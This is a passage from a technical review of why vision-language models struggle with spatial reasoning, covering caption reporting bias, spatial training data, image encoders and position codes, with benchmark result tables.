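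All but two of the 37 models were more accurate on the right hand. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Pro and EgoThinker-7B, a model trained for first-person video. Accuracy on the left hand ranged from 9.2% to 80.6%, and the difference between the hands tended to be smaller in the strongest models.

The same bias appears when the hands belong to a robot. In *ENACT*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models views from the camera of a simulated robot doing household tasks, along with a list of changes, such as the right hand taking hold of a drill. In separate versions of the task, the models had to order shuffled pictures to match the list or order shuffled changes to match the pictures.

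The researchers found that when GPT-5 mini ordered pictures, it mistook 9.38% of the left hand's changes for changes to the right hand, and 4.67% of the right hand's for changes to the left. The model also did better on the right hand when it ordered the changes. The difference between the hands is much smaller than in SOMA, perhaps because the list already stated which hand was involved and the model only had to match it to a picture.

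Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-5 mini did worse when the camera's view was less like a human's. Its accuracy fell significantly when they widened the field of view well beyond the standard setting, and when they raised the camera by half a metre in the task of ordering pictures. Repainting the robot, even in a human skin tone, made no significant difference.

### Following a pointing finger

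Understanding a pointing gesture requires knowing both the pose of the hand and the layout of the scene. The finger defines a line in space, and the target is the first object on that line, though another object may appear closer to the fingertip in the picture.

In an invented example, positions are given in metres to the right of the camera, above it and in front of it. A fingertip at (0.1, −0.2, 0.5) points at a lamp at (−0.5, 0, 2.5), and a bag hangs at (0.5, −0.6, 2). Dividing the first two numbers by the third gives the position in the picture, which is (0.2, −0.4) for the fingertip, (−0.2, 0) for the lamp and (0.25, −0.3) for the bag. In the picture, the bag is about five times closer to the fingertip than the lamp is, although in the room it is about a metre from the line along which the finger points.

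*Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 10,567 simulated samples and 1,162 real ones. For each simulated sample, a program chose an object in an existing 3D scene, placed a camera near it and turned a virtual hand so that the index finger pointed at the object. It rejected the sample if anything blocked the line from the fingertip to the object. For the real samples, eight volunteers wearing smart glasses pointed at things in shops, streets and homes and named them aloud. The questions are about the target's identity, use, surroundings or printed text, and some contain a false assumption. The table gives percentage accuracy for people, a leading proprietary model and three open models before and after fine-tuning on the simulated scenes.

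| | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.80 | 96.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.44 | 72.00 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 48.17 | 46.44 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, fine-tuned | 80.93 | 59.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.29 | 58.14 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 81.36 | 71.96 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.28 | 64.30 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, fine-tuned | 82.20 | 71.84 |

Across both sets, people scored 95.9% and the leading proprietary models scored around 60%. Li and colleagues examined 400 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B. In most of them, the model either chose something right beside the finger or ignored the gesture and chose a conspicuous object elsewhere. In one real scene, a user pointed at a white jacket, but the finger appeared closer to a brown one in the picture, and both models got it wrong.

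Mentioning the gesture in the question didn't help much. On the simulated scenes, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51.03% when the question referred to the object the user was pointing at and 59.53% when it used only the word "this". A model that used the gesture to identify the object should have scored higher with the more explicit wording, or at least no lower.

Fine-tuning on the simulated scenes raised the overall scores of the eight open models by 15 to 25 points, and the fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B corrected more than half of the sampled errors that came from misreading the gesture. The gains were smaller on real pictures. Li and colleagues think that people point in more varied ways than the simulated hands do, and that real scenes are more cluttered, for instance behind the arm. On the real pictures, the best fine-tuned open model only matched the untuned Gemini 3 Pro, 24 points below people.

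## First explanation: training data say little about space

Fine-tuning models on hand positions and pointing gestures raised their scores on both, which suggests that their earlier training had included too few examples. The same shortage could explain why models answer questions about space poorly in general. People seldom mention what everyone can see, so their captions name the objects in a picture far more often than they describe its layout. A model that learns by matching pictures to captions learns only from what the captions contain, and therefore learns layout poorly. The evidence for this last step is weaker than the evidence for the earlier ones.

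### What caption writers leave out

Researchers call the omission of obvious facts reporting bias. In written English, "people murder" is a more common phrase than "people breathe", because nobody needs to be told that people breathe. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to captions, using the philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 rules of conversation. According to Grice, speakers give only as much information as the listener needs, and they stay relevant and clear. Someone captioning a photograph of two pets will usually write "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" would emphasize the cat without explanation and leave unclear whose left the writer means.

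*A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) reports on 500 photographs that annotators had labelled in detail. Each photograph had 8.04 main objects on average, and a caption mentioned 2.7 of them. Eight objects form 28 pairs, each with its own left–right, above–below and near–far relation, so a one-sentence caption can describe very few of these relations.

Writers might also omit layout because it is hard to put into words. To test this, Kamath and colleagues paid people to caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. Three of the sets came from existing datasets, and the researchers wrote the fourth. They counted the captions that described each kind of information.

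| Instructions | Spatial relations (%) | Counts (%) | Negations (%) | Before or after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO: no request for any of these | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5: asks for counts and positions | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo: asks for counts and positions | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| New: asks for all four | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

People can describe positions when asked, so leaving them out is at least partly a habit. But four in five captions still left positions out after an explicit request. With only 100 captions per set, the rise from 8% to 14% could also be due to chance.

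### How often spatial words occur

Before the captioning study, Kamath and colleagues searched the training text of several models for phrases such as "right of". Because this search also finds "right of way", they read 100 matches from each collection and estimated how many described a relation visible in the picture. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Beyond*, ran a similar search on other collections and filtered out phrases such as "under $25". The table gives the percentage of texts with spatial wording.

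| Collection | Matches | Estimated genuine | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (web pictures with their alt text) | 0.3 | 0.1 | Kamath and colleagues |
| LAION-2B | 0.22 | – | Zhang and colleagues |
| CC-3M | 0.51 | – | Zhang and colleagues |
| SBU Captions | 1.44 | – | Zhang and colleagues |
| COCO (paid caption writers) | 3.7 | 3.7 | Kamath and colleagues |
| Molmo training data | 3.3 | 2.2 | Kamath and colleagues |
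| LLaVA-1.5 training data | 5.8 | 4.7 | Kamath and colleagues |
| ShareGPT4V-PT (detailed captions) | 64.71 | – | Zhang and colleagues |

The word "black" occurs in 3.2% of LAION captions, about 30 times as often as all genuine spatial wording combined. This fits earlier tests, in which models handled colour much better than position. Colour words are also easier to learn from few examples, since black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour.

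The exact percentages depend on what researchers count. *Getting it Right* (2024) added up the rates of 11 spatial phrases and got 6.03% for LAION captions and 21.05% for COCO captions. The study also had the same pictures captioned again with attention to space, and the new captions contained about three spatial phrases per picture. Both studies found that web captions contain much less spatial wording than COCO's.

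If LAION-2B has two billion captions and 0.1% of them describe spatial relations, that is still two million captions, so rarity can't be the whole problem. Many of them are ambiguous because, as *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) argues, writers rarely make clear whose viewpoint they are using. Some descriptions are also wrong. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training text, and Kamath and colleagues found "left of" in that text where the object was on the right.

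### What caption matching rewards

Even an accurate spatial caption teaches a model little if the model can match it to its picture without understanding the spatial relation. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) examines this in CLIP and three other models of that period. A model that behaves like a bag of words registers which words a sentence contains but ignores their order.

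One of their tests pairs a picture with two captions that contain the same words, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The test has 23,937 such cases, and guessing would score 50%. On spatial relations, CLIP scored 56% and BLIP, a model that also learns to write captions, scored 66%. BLIP gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%. BLIP did much better at matching properties to the right objects (88%), while CLIP scored 62%.

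The researchers then asked why such weak models did so well on the standard test of the time, finding the right caption for a picture in a large collection. They shuffled the words of every caption, so that the horse sentence became "eating the grass horse the". They also tried cutting each picture into nine pieces and rearranging them. Most models lost little accuracy either way. Few other pictures in the collection show a horse and grass, so a model can usually find the right match without using the order of the words or the layout of the picture.

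Contrastive training sets the same task, and CLIP's error for a picture falls as its own caption's share of the total exponentiated score rises. If no other caption in the batch mentions a horse, a model that ignores word order can push this share towards 1 and the error towards 0, which leaves nothing to gain from learning order. Now add the caption with the order reversed. A model that ignores order gives both captions the same score s, so the error is

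−log [ exp(s) / (exp(s) + exp(s) + …) ] ≥ log 2 ≈ 0.69,

however well it recognises horses. The only way to get below 0.69 is to use the order of the words.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built such cases into CLIP's training by adding reordered captions and very similar pictures to each batch. The model became significantly better at relations and properties, which is good evidence that the training task, as well as the data, had held CLIP back. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) suggests that this finding may apply mainly to the link between pictures and text. Unlike CLIP, newer encoders such as SigLIP 2 also learn to predict where a described region lies, so their training rewards recording position.

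### Whether the shortage lowers the scores

Kamath and colleagues looked for a link between spatial wording and performance on 412 photographs from What'sUp. CLIP models trained on LAION scored 26.0–30.6%, where guessing gives 25%. They also compared 32 such models, trained on 80 million to two billion pictures, and found that neither more data nor a larger model improved the spatial scores. Adding captions translated from other languages did not help either (27.4%, against 30.6% without them), so captions in other languages probably leave out positions too.

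The link is much weaker in models that write answers:

| Model | Genuine spatial wording in training data (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4.7 | 37.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 4.7 | 61.7 |
| Molmo 7B-O | 2.2 | 75.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 2.2 | 87.6 |

Molmo's training data had less than half as much spatial wording as LLaVA-1.5's, but Molmo did better. Its data also contained object coordinates, which the word count left out, and Molmo may have learned position directly from them. The two LLaVA-1.5 models were trained on the same data, but their scores differ by 24 points, so model size mattered here, although it had not for CLIP. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 98.3% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 98.5%, but their developers have not published enough about the training data to show why they scored so high.

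The team's one controlled training experiment concerned counting. LLaVA-1.5-13B improved from 49.8% to 54.4% after fine-tuning on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counts, but only to 50.7% after fine-tuning on the same number of examples with few counts. The researchers lacked the resources to collect a large set of spatial captions and train a model on it.

### Why taste and smell may suffer less

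The shortage of spatial captions can't by itself explain the PerceptualQA results, because text-only models, which aren't trained on picture–caption pairs, had the same large gap between vision and the other senses. The explanation has to include ordinary text, where writers also say little about layout. Captions don't make up for this when a developer adds pictures.

Reporting bias should also affect taste, since everyone knows that lemons are sour. A possible difference is that "lemons are sour" describes a kind of thing, so a recipe, dictionary or gardening guide needs to state it only once for it to apply to every lemon. The height of someone's elbows when their hands are behind their back depends on their posture. People have little reason to record such facts, and there are endlessly many postures, so a model has to work out the answer from more general facts about arms.

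This is a hypothesis. The PerceptualQA scores fit it, but they would also fit a general weakness in multi-step reasoning. Researchers could test it directly by counting the statements in a model's training text that are relevant to each question, then checking whether accuracy rises with the count and whether the gap between taste and posture disappears among questions with equal counts.

### Still pictures and bodily experience

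Yang and colleagues offer a broader version of the data explanation. They argue that people rarely put into words the bodily imagination that PerceptualQA requires, and that VLMs learn mostly from still pictures paired with text, which capture only surface appearance. Labelling enough of the physical world by hand would cost too much. They propose training on video, recordings of brain activity during perception, and signals from touch sensors and motion capture. They also suggest training models together with agents that act in real or simulated environments, so that a model can learn the effects of its actions.

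Yang and colleagues did not test these remedies, but other researchers have tried some of them, with encouraging but narrow results for video. *ACE-Brain-0.7* (2026) compares two copies of Qwen3.5-9B, only one of which had first-person video in its fine-tuning data. That copy averaged 74.6% over six tests, against 71.6% for the other. About three quarters of the difference came from a 14-point gain on EgoPlan-Bench, which itself uses first-person video. On the other five tests, the two copies were within 1.6 points of each other. In *Scaling Spatial Reasoning in MLLMs through Programmatic Data Synthesis* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned well from still pictures at first but then levelled off, and a mixture of pictures and video began to give better results as the training set grew towards 300,000 samples.

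There is also far less first-person video than captioned pictures. Zamani and Ziaeetabar (2026) point out in *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* that the largest collection, Ego4D, has 3,670 hours, while researchers can draw on billions of picture–text pairs.

Simulators can produce unlimited material with exact labels. *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) reports that Bagel, an open model that both interprets and generates pictures, improved on three outside tests after training on simulated rooms:

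| Test | Bagel | Bagel after training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScanNet | 40.5 | 52.0 | 63.5 |
| MindCube | 39.5 | 47.5 | 47.8 |
| All-Angles | 40.0 | 50.0 | 51.8 |

The gains of 8 to 11.5 points carried over to tests the training had not targeted, but they only raised a weak model to or near the level of an ordinary one.

In all these experiments, the model watches but does not act, so they don't test the strongest form of the embodiment argument. Two earlier results are some evidence against it. Recordings of the wearer's body movements raised scores on questions about first-person video by at most one point, and GPT-5, which has never had a body, beat the average person at combining imagined letters.

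### Training on millions of spatial questions

If a shortage of spatial data causes the weakness, supplying the data should remove it. For *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled about 8.5 million question–answer pairs. Roughly 4 million came from existing collections. The researchers generated the other 4.5 million from 3D scans of rooms and similar sources, emphasizing changes of viewpoint, which earlier collections had mostly neglected. They trained several open models on all the pairs without changing the models' design, and called the resulting models SenseNova-SI. The table gives scores before and after training on five of the eight spatial tests, and the average over all eight.

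| Test | Humans | InternVL3-8B before | After | Qwen3-VL-8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (room layout from video) | 79.2 | 42.1 | 68.8 | 57.9 | 64.8 |
| MindCube (a scene from a few views) | 94.5 | 41.5 | 85.7 | 29.4 | 73.8 |
| MMSI-Bench (expert questions on several pictures) | 97.2 | 28.0 | 43.3 | 31.1 | 38.1 |
| BLINK (basic perception, such as relative depth) | 95.7 | 53.5 | 63.9 | 66.7 | 61.9 |
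| EmbSpatial (relations in first-person views) | 90.3 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 77.7 | 72.5 |
| Average of eight tests | – | 45.7 | 61.5 | 50.6 | 58.1 |

The largest gain, on MindCube, is the least informative about new tasks, because the training data included 10,000 examples made for that benchmark. On MMSI-Bench, whose questions experts wrote by hand, the better model still scored more than 50 points below people. Both models got worse at EmbSpatial.

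Cai and colleagues checked whether their model had only learned patterns in how the questions were written. Its MindCube score fell from 85.6% to 52.5% without the pictures, so the model did use them, but the lower score is still well above the 33% expected from guessing. An earlier model trained only on MindCube's own questions scored 51.7% with the pictures and 50.7% without them.

Some of what SenseNova-SI learned carried over to different tasks. With no training on controlling a simulated robot arm, it did so better than the model it came from. Its success rate on instructions about space was 16.6%, up from 10.4%, and 33.3%, up from 20.8%, when the prompt helped it identify the objects. GPT-4o reached 37.5% without that help and 45.8% with it. In a separate experiment, a model trained only to relate first-person views to views from outside also improved at finding paths through mazes.

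Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSpatial*, generated another 3 million examples and mixed them with 800,000 from SenseNova-SI and an equal share of general material. Four models trained on this mixture gained between 5.4 and 9.5 points on average over eight spatial tests, but scores fell on some general tests. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 55.2% to 49.4% on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with pictures.

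In the OpenSpatial experiments, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 50.0% before the training, 57.6% after training on a fifth of the data and 59.7% after training on all of it. The first fifth therefore accounted for 7.6 of the 9.7 points gained.

Liu and colleagues trained the same model on each of four collections of 500,000 to 800,000 examples, and most collections were strongest on particular tests. The version that scored highest on VSI-Bench (57.0%) was 18 points below the best version on CV-Bench's 3D questions.

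### How far the gains carry over

A later test shows these models' limits more clearly. In *SpaceCast-Bench*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) show a model several views of a real room, describe a change such as moving a chair or rotating the whole layout, and ask about the result, which the model never sees. Some questions involve no change, for comparison. People scored 87.2%, and the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 58.0%. Six models with special spatial training, including a version of SenseNova-SI, scored 25.7–29.1%, compared with 25.9% for guessing. Ordinary open models did better, and even the small Qwen3-VL-4B scored 34.0%.

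Li and colleagues conclude that existing spatial training does not transfer to predicting changes. When they added a written list of the objects' 3D positions, the leading commercial models gained 30.7 points on average, while the models specialized through spatial training lost 3.3. This suggests that the specialized models had adapted to particular kinds of input. The comparison can't show that the training did harm, because the test left out some of the models the specialized models were built from.

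The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-4B on questions from their own generator, using rooms that do not appear in the test. Its score rose from 34.0% to 65.7%, higher than that of any commercial model they had tried. Its average on six other spatial tests rose only from 33.5% to 38.1%, less than a sixth of the first gain, and its score on MindCube fell slightly.

Much smaller training sets have produced broader gains in newer models. In *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (2026), Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned from at most 50,000 spatial examples with written reasoning. It improved on nine of ten outside spatial tests and on all eight general ones, with a gain of 7.9 points on visual puzzles, and 10,000 examples were enough for most of this improvement. *Constella* (2026) used 2,500 training questions and reports improvement on all nine outside tests, by 19.02 points on one and at most 7.78 on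 the rest.

A simple shortage of data doesn't easily explain these results, because 2,500 questions could not have supplied millions of missing facts about layout. More likely, the newer models had already learned a good deal about space, and the extra training taught them to apply it.

### Whether more data would be enough

Zhang and colleagues argue in *Scaling and Beyond*, a position paper from April 2025, that larger models and more of the same data will not produce spatial reasoning, partly because text describes space poorly. A sentence usually relates two objects, so a full description of a crowded room becomes long and ambiguous, and existing datasets hardly ever describe transformations such as rotation. They therefore call for better spatial labels and worked reasoning in the training data, and for changes to the image encoder, the connector, the language model and the training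 objective.

The teams that scaled up the data partly agree. Cai and colleagues saw diminishing gains and think more data alone is unlikely to bring models to human level. Liu and colleagues also saw this and infer that further progress would require exponentially more data. Kamath and colleagues add that CLIP would need an impossible amount of data, because people write captions the same way however large the dataset is.

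The pessimistic forecast no longer holds for simple relations, though. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 now beat people at judging left and right or near and far in photographs of tabletops. Their developers have not disclosed how much of this success came from size, spatial training data or design changes, so it can't settle the dispute. The forecast has held up better for rotation and changes of viewpoint, where the leading models still do far worse than people.

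In *Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Mallahnezhad, Jafaripour and colleagues (2026) reviewed spatial training sets of up to 2 billion examples. They conclude that the studies support the view that spatial data matter, but don't rule out that a model's design or training objective matters too. If a model learns a skill after extra training, its design permits that skill, but its original failure may still have had a cause other than a lack of spatial data.

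In the SpaceCast-Bench experiment, Li and colleagues froze the encoder and adjusted only the connector and the language model, yet accuracy on questions about unchanged rooms rose from 39.9% to 76.7%. The encoder must already have been passing on much of the information those questions require, unless the model had learned patterns in the generated questions that let it answer without using the visual input.

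## Second explanation: the image encoder and its position codes

Training raised the SpaceCast-Bench scores without changing the image encoder, yet many researchers trace spatial errors to the encoder, or to the way its output reaches the language model. They make two claims, which need separate tests:

- An encoder trained to match pictures with captions keeps what a thing is and loses where it lies.
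- Turning the grid of patches into a single line of visual tokens discards the layout.

Both claims concern questions with pictures, so neither can account for the low visual scores of text-only models on PerceptualQA.

### What caption-trained encoders keep

CLIP's near-chance scores on captions that differ only in their spatial words are weaker evidence for the first claim than they seem, because they come from comparing a single list of numbers for the whole picture with one for the whole caption. A VLM built on CLIP receives a separate list for each patch of the picture rather than the single list.

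Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Readout Blindness*, left the encoder unchanged and replaced only the final comparison. For the caption "the cup is left of the plate", their method compares the word "cup" with every patch and averages the positions of the patches that match it, giving better matches more weight. It does the same for "plate" and then calculates

D = e · (c_cup − c_plate),

where c_cup and c_plate are the average positions and e is an arrow of length 1 in the direction that the caption names. Suppose the cup is 0.3 of the way across the picture and the plate 0.7. For "left of", e points left, so D = −1 × (0.3 − 0.7) = 0.4. The caption with the two objects swapped gets −0.4, and the method picks the first.

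The table gives accuracy in per cent on left-or-right questions with two captions each. The last column repeats the new comparison using an unrelated picture, to check that the questions can't be answered from the captions alone.

| Encoder | Usual score | Comparing positions | Comparing positions, unrelated picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 49.64 | 90.45 | 49.03 |
| NegCLIP | 50.26 | 89.13 | 48.65 |
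| SigLIP 2 | 49.95 | 92.09 | 49.46 |

NegCLIP, the version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained on reordered captions, still performed at chance when telling left from right with the usual score, and the new score did not improve its results.

Li and colleagues also prove that some ways of scoring can't distinguish the two captions however good the encoder is. A score that depends only on which words occur gives both captions the same value. So does one that relies on the distance between patches, because that distance is the same in both directions. These proofs don't cover CLIP's own score, which gives the two captions different values but scores the correct one higher only about half the time.

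The encoders did differ on the What'sUp photographs with furniture. The same method scored 31.62% with CLIP and 74.26% with SigLIP 2, compared with 25% for guessing, and CLIP more often failed to find the objects at all. SigLIP 2's training also covered location, so this result fits a weaker form of the first claim, that plain caption matching makes an encoder's location information less precise but does not erase it.

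The method also relies on information that a VLM may not have, because it takes each patch's position from the grid and not from the numbers that describe the patch. The 90% result therefore shows that CLIP records which patches contain a cup. The next stage can use this to locate the cup only if it also has each patch's position.

Probes test the encoder's numbers more directly. In *Sophon*, Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026) describe a benchmark in which each picture shows a cluster of blue points and a red copy that differs by one shift, change of scale or rotation. The question is which way the red points should move to match the blue ones. They trained probes on every layer of five encoders and took the best layer of each. All five reached 83–85%, including DINOv2, which learned from pictures without any captions, so caption training is unlikely to be what limits them.

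The probes' average combines scores of 97–100% on shifts and changes of scale with scores of only 57–78% on rotations. These rotations are two-dimensional, so the argument about the complexity of turning objects in three dimensions doesn't explain the lower scores.

A controlled comparison by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Data or Language Supervision*, points to the same conclusion. They trained two encoders of the same design on the same 10 million pictures. One learned by matching pictures to captions, as CLIP does. The other used DINO, which compares altered views of the same picture and needs no text. The researchers then built a LLaVA-1.5 model on each encoder and tested both models on 20 sets of questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

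| Questions | Caption matching | Pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| General | 46.2 | 46.0 |
| Reasoning | 41.2 | 41.5 |
| Documents and charts | 33.2 | 33.1 |
| Reading text in pictures | 47.5 | 40.0 |

The picture-only encoder was slightly better on some questions that depend mainly on visual detail, but the only large difference favoured caption matching. If captions taught encoders to ignore location, we would expect the encoder trained without them to have a clearer lead somewhere. The test is limited, though, because the encoders were small, the training set was a fortieth the size of CLIP's original one, and none of the four categories isolates spatial relations.

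Liu and colleagues also looked for pairs of pictures that one encoder treated as similar and the other did not. The caption-trained encoder grouped pictures by kind of object and by the text in them, while the DINO encoder grouped them by colour and style. This supports the idea that an encoder learns what things are from captions. But the DINO encoder was less sensitive to changes of orientation, so training without captions didn't make it better at recording which way something faces.

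### A line and a grid

The second claim concerns the step after the encoder, where the visual tokens enter the language model row after row. Most language models mark position with a rotary code. Attention compares two tokens by multiplying a list of numbers from one, q, with a list from the other, k. The rotary code splits each list into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and turns the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. For tokens at positions m and n, the comparison becomes

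score = qᵀ R(n − m) k,

where R(n − m) turns each pair by its own fixed speed times the difference between the positions. Only the difference matters, so the code tells the network how far apart two tokens are.

*OMEGA* (2025) sets out the two ways of numbering visual tokens. A one-dimensional code numbers every token, whether it comes from a word or a patch, by its place in the whole sequence. A two-dimensional code gives each visual token the row and column of its patch. Take a picture of three rows and four columns:

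| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Row 1** | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| **Row 2** | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

Token 1 is directly above token 5 in the picture, but they are four steps, or a whole row, apart in the line. Tokens 3 and 4 are next to each other in the line but at opposite edges of the picture. A two-dimensional code places token 5 one row below token 1 in the same column, and token 4 one row below token 3 and three columns to its left.

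The line also mixes up directions. Moving from token 0 to token 3 is a move of three columns to the right, while moving from token 1 to token 4 is a move of one row down and one column to the left. Both moves are three steps along the line, so a pair that turns by 0.1 radians per step turns by 0.3 radians in both cases. A two-dimensional code distinguishes the two moves by using some pairs for rows and the others for columns. For the first move, the row pairs don't turn and the column pairs turn by 0.3 radians. For the second, the row pairs turn by 0.1 radians and the column pairs by −0.1.

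A one-dimensional position code preserves a picture's two-dimensional layout but makes it harder to use, particularly when pictures have different widths. In the picture above, token 9 lies in row 2 and column 1 because 9 = 2 × 4 + 1, and a network that has learned the width of the grid can do the same sum. *OMEGA*'s conclusion that visual tokens lose their two-dimensional relationships in such a code is therefore too strong.

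The claim also leaves out the encoder, which applies its own position code while the patches are still a grid. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) investigates how a VLM can understand two-dimensional relations from a one-dimensional sequence by examining the position information that the encoder has already put into each visual token.

### Four encoders, with and without a grid code

In *Spatial Reasoning Is Not a Free Lunch*, Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested both claims by rebuilding LLaVA-1.5. They kept its 7-billion-parameter language model, training data and two-stage training, and changed only the encoder. They used CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. AIMv2 learns by predicting the patches of a picture and then the words of its caption. They trained eight models, one with and one without a two-dimensional rotary position code for each encoder.

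The table gives accuracy in per cent, first without the two-dimensional code and then with it. It includes Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest ready-made model overall in the study, for comparison.

| Test | CLIP | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 | AIMv2 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP (details that CLIP tends to miss) | 57.7 / 51.3 | 43.3 / 50.7 | 42.7 / 48.0 | 51.3 / 56.0 | 77.0 |
| CV-Bench, 2D part | 49.0 / 44.3 | 41.2 / 42.5 | 44.2 / 41.5 | 46.6 / 43.2 | 75.4 |
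| VSR (true or false statements about relations) | 55.8 / 57.2 | 54.9 / 57.7 | 52.7 / 56.5 | 56.2 / 60.3 | 89.1 |
| GQA (questions about objects and relations) | 33.2 / 34.4 | 25.6 / 38.4 | 24.0 / 34.6 | 32.5 / 32.3 | 60.4 |
| TopViewRS (maps seen from above) | 38.4 / 28.3 | 34.9 / 29.5 | 37.1 / 33.0 | 33.9 / 33.8 | 45.6 |
| TallyQA (counting) | 70.7 / 65.4 | 67.2 / 61.6 | 68.4 / 64.6 | 71.0 / 69.0 | 80.0 |
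| CountBenchQA (counting) | 46.8 / 29.0 | 58.1 / 48.3 | 53.2 / 40.2 | 73.9 / 71.9 | 89.1 |

Alam and colleagues conclude that the choice of encoder strongly affects spatial performance and that AIMv2 gives the most consistent improvement. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own table. They name AIMv2 as the best LLaVA encoder on CV-Bench, but the original CLIP version scored 2.4 points higher. CLIP also came first on TopViewRS and on MMVP, even though MMVP consists of pictures that CLIP confuses.

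A new encoder produced a large gain only in counting. AIMv2 raised CountBenchQA from 46.8% to 73.9%, closing 27 of the 42 points between LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. An earlier paper by Alam and colleagues, *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models*, gives the same results and suggests that the captions in AIMv2's training data helped with counting. If so, the gain partly supports the data explanation. On VSR, the test closest to left-or-right questions, the best new version closed 4.5 points of a 33-point gap.

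The two-dimensional code raised scores in 11 of the 28 comparisons and lowered them in 17. It raised every encoder's score on VSR, by 1.4 to 4.1 points, but lowered every encoder's scores on both counting tests and on the maps. If flattening the grid into a line were the main cause of spatial errors, restoring the grid should have helped more broadly.

The experiment can't settle the question, partly because the two papers describe the position code differently. The earlier paper describes adding it to the attention inside the image encoder, and the later one describes using it while the model combines picture and text. Only the later description would test the flattening claim. The encoders also had different training data, so swapping them changed more than the training method. All pictures were only 256 by 256 pixels, and the tables give one score per model with no margin of error, so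 differences of a point or two mean little. The comparison with Qwen2.5-VL is also rough, since that model learned from different and larger data.

### Mirroring the position code

A more direct approach is to disturb the position codes of a trained model. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?* with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has two-dimensional position codes in both its encoder and its language model. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

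| Change | What'sUp | Relations in ordinary photographs | Properties of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 87.3 | 90.8 |
| Rows and columns shuffled in the language model | 80.8 | 76.8 | 90.6 |
| Rows and columns shuffled in the encoder | 9.0 | 34.9 | 85.9 |

Shuffling the position codes in the image encoder ruined the answers about spatial relations but hardly affected those about properties such as colour. Shuffling positions in the language model lowered scores on relations by 6 to 11 points. The model therefore needs the encoder's position codes to answer questions about relations. But shuffling damages the input in general, so this result can't show that the model reads direction from those codes.

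Cui and colleagues designed an edit that should reverse left and right instead of merely scrambling them. For 383 left-or-right questions from CV-Bench, they proceeded as follows:

1. They recorded the model's answer to the original picture.
2. They flipped the picture horizontally, so that a cup on the left moved to the right, and recorded the answer again.
3. They went back to the original picture and renumbered only the columns in the encoder's position code. In a grid W columns wide, column w became column W − 1 − w, and every pixel stayed where it was.
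4. They compared this answer with the one for the flipped picture.
5. They repeated the test with the column numbers in the language model, and then with the order in which the visual tokens enter it.

Step 3 should produce the flipped-picture answer if the model gets left and right from the encoder's position code, and step 5 should produce it if the model gets them from the token sequence.

The table's first two columns give the percentage of all 383 questions on which an answer matched the one for the flipped picture. The last two give the percentage of answers that changed among questions the model had answered correctly for both the original and the flipped picture.

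| Model | Match: original | Match: encoder mirrored | Changed: encoder mirrored | Changed: language model mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.6 | 93.2 | 95.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.3 | 89.6 | 93.9 | 2.0 |
| InternVL3-2B | 19.8 | 84.3 | 88.5 | 2.5 |

Mirroring the encoder's columns produced the same answer as flipping the picture on 84.3–93.2% of the questions. It changed only 3–8% of the answers about above and below, so it didn't simply confuse the models. Reordering the visual tokens changed at most 3% of the left-or-right answers.

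In a reverse test that gave consistent results, the researchers flipped the picture but gave each patch its original column number, so the code no longer matched the contents. The answers moved away from the flipped-picture answer on 76–91% of the questions. When the researchers removed the column information from the encoder, accuracy on left-right questions fell to about 50% in the models they tested.

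In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the effect came mainly from the 4 of the encoder's 32 layers that let every patch attend to the whole picture. The other 28 work within small windows. Mirroring the columns in those four layers changed as many answers as mirroring them everywhere (95.4%), and the last layer alone accounted for 72.5%. Mirroring the columns in the other 28 layers changed 6.7%.

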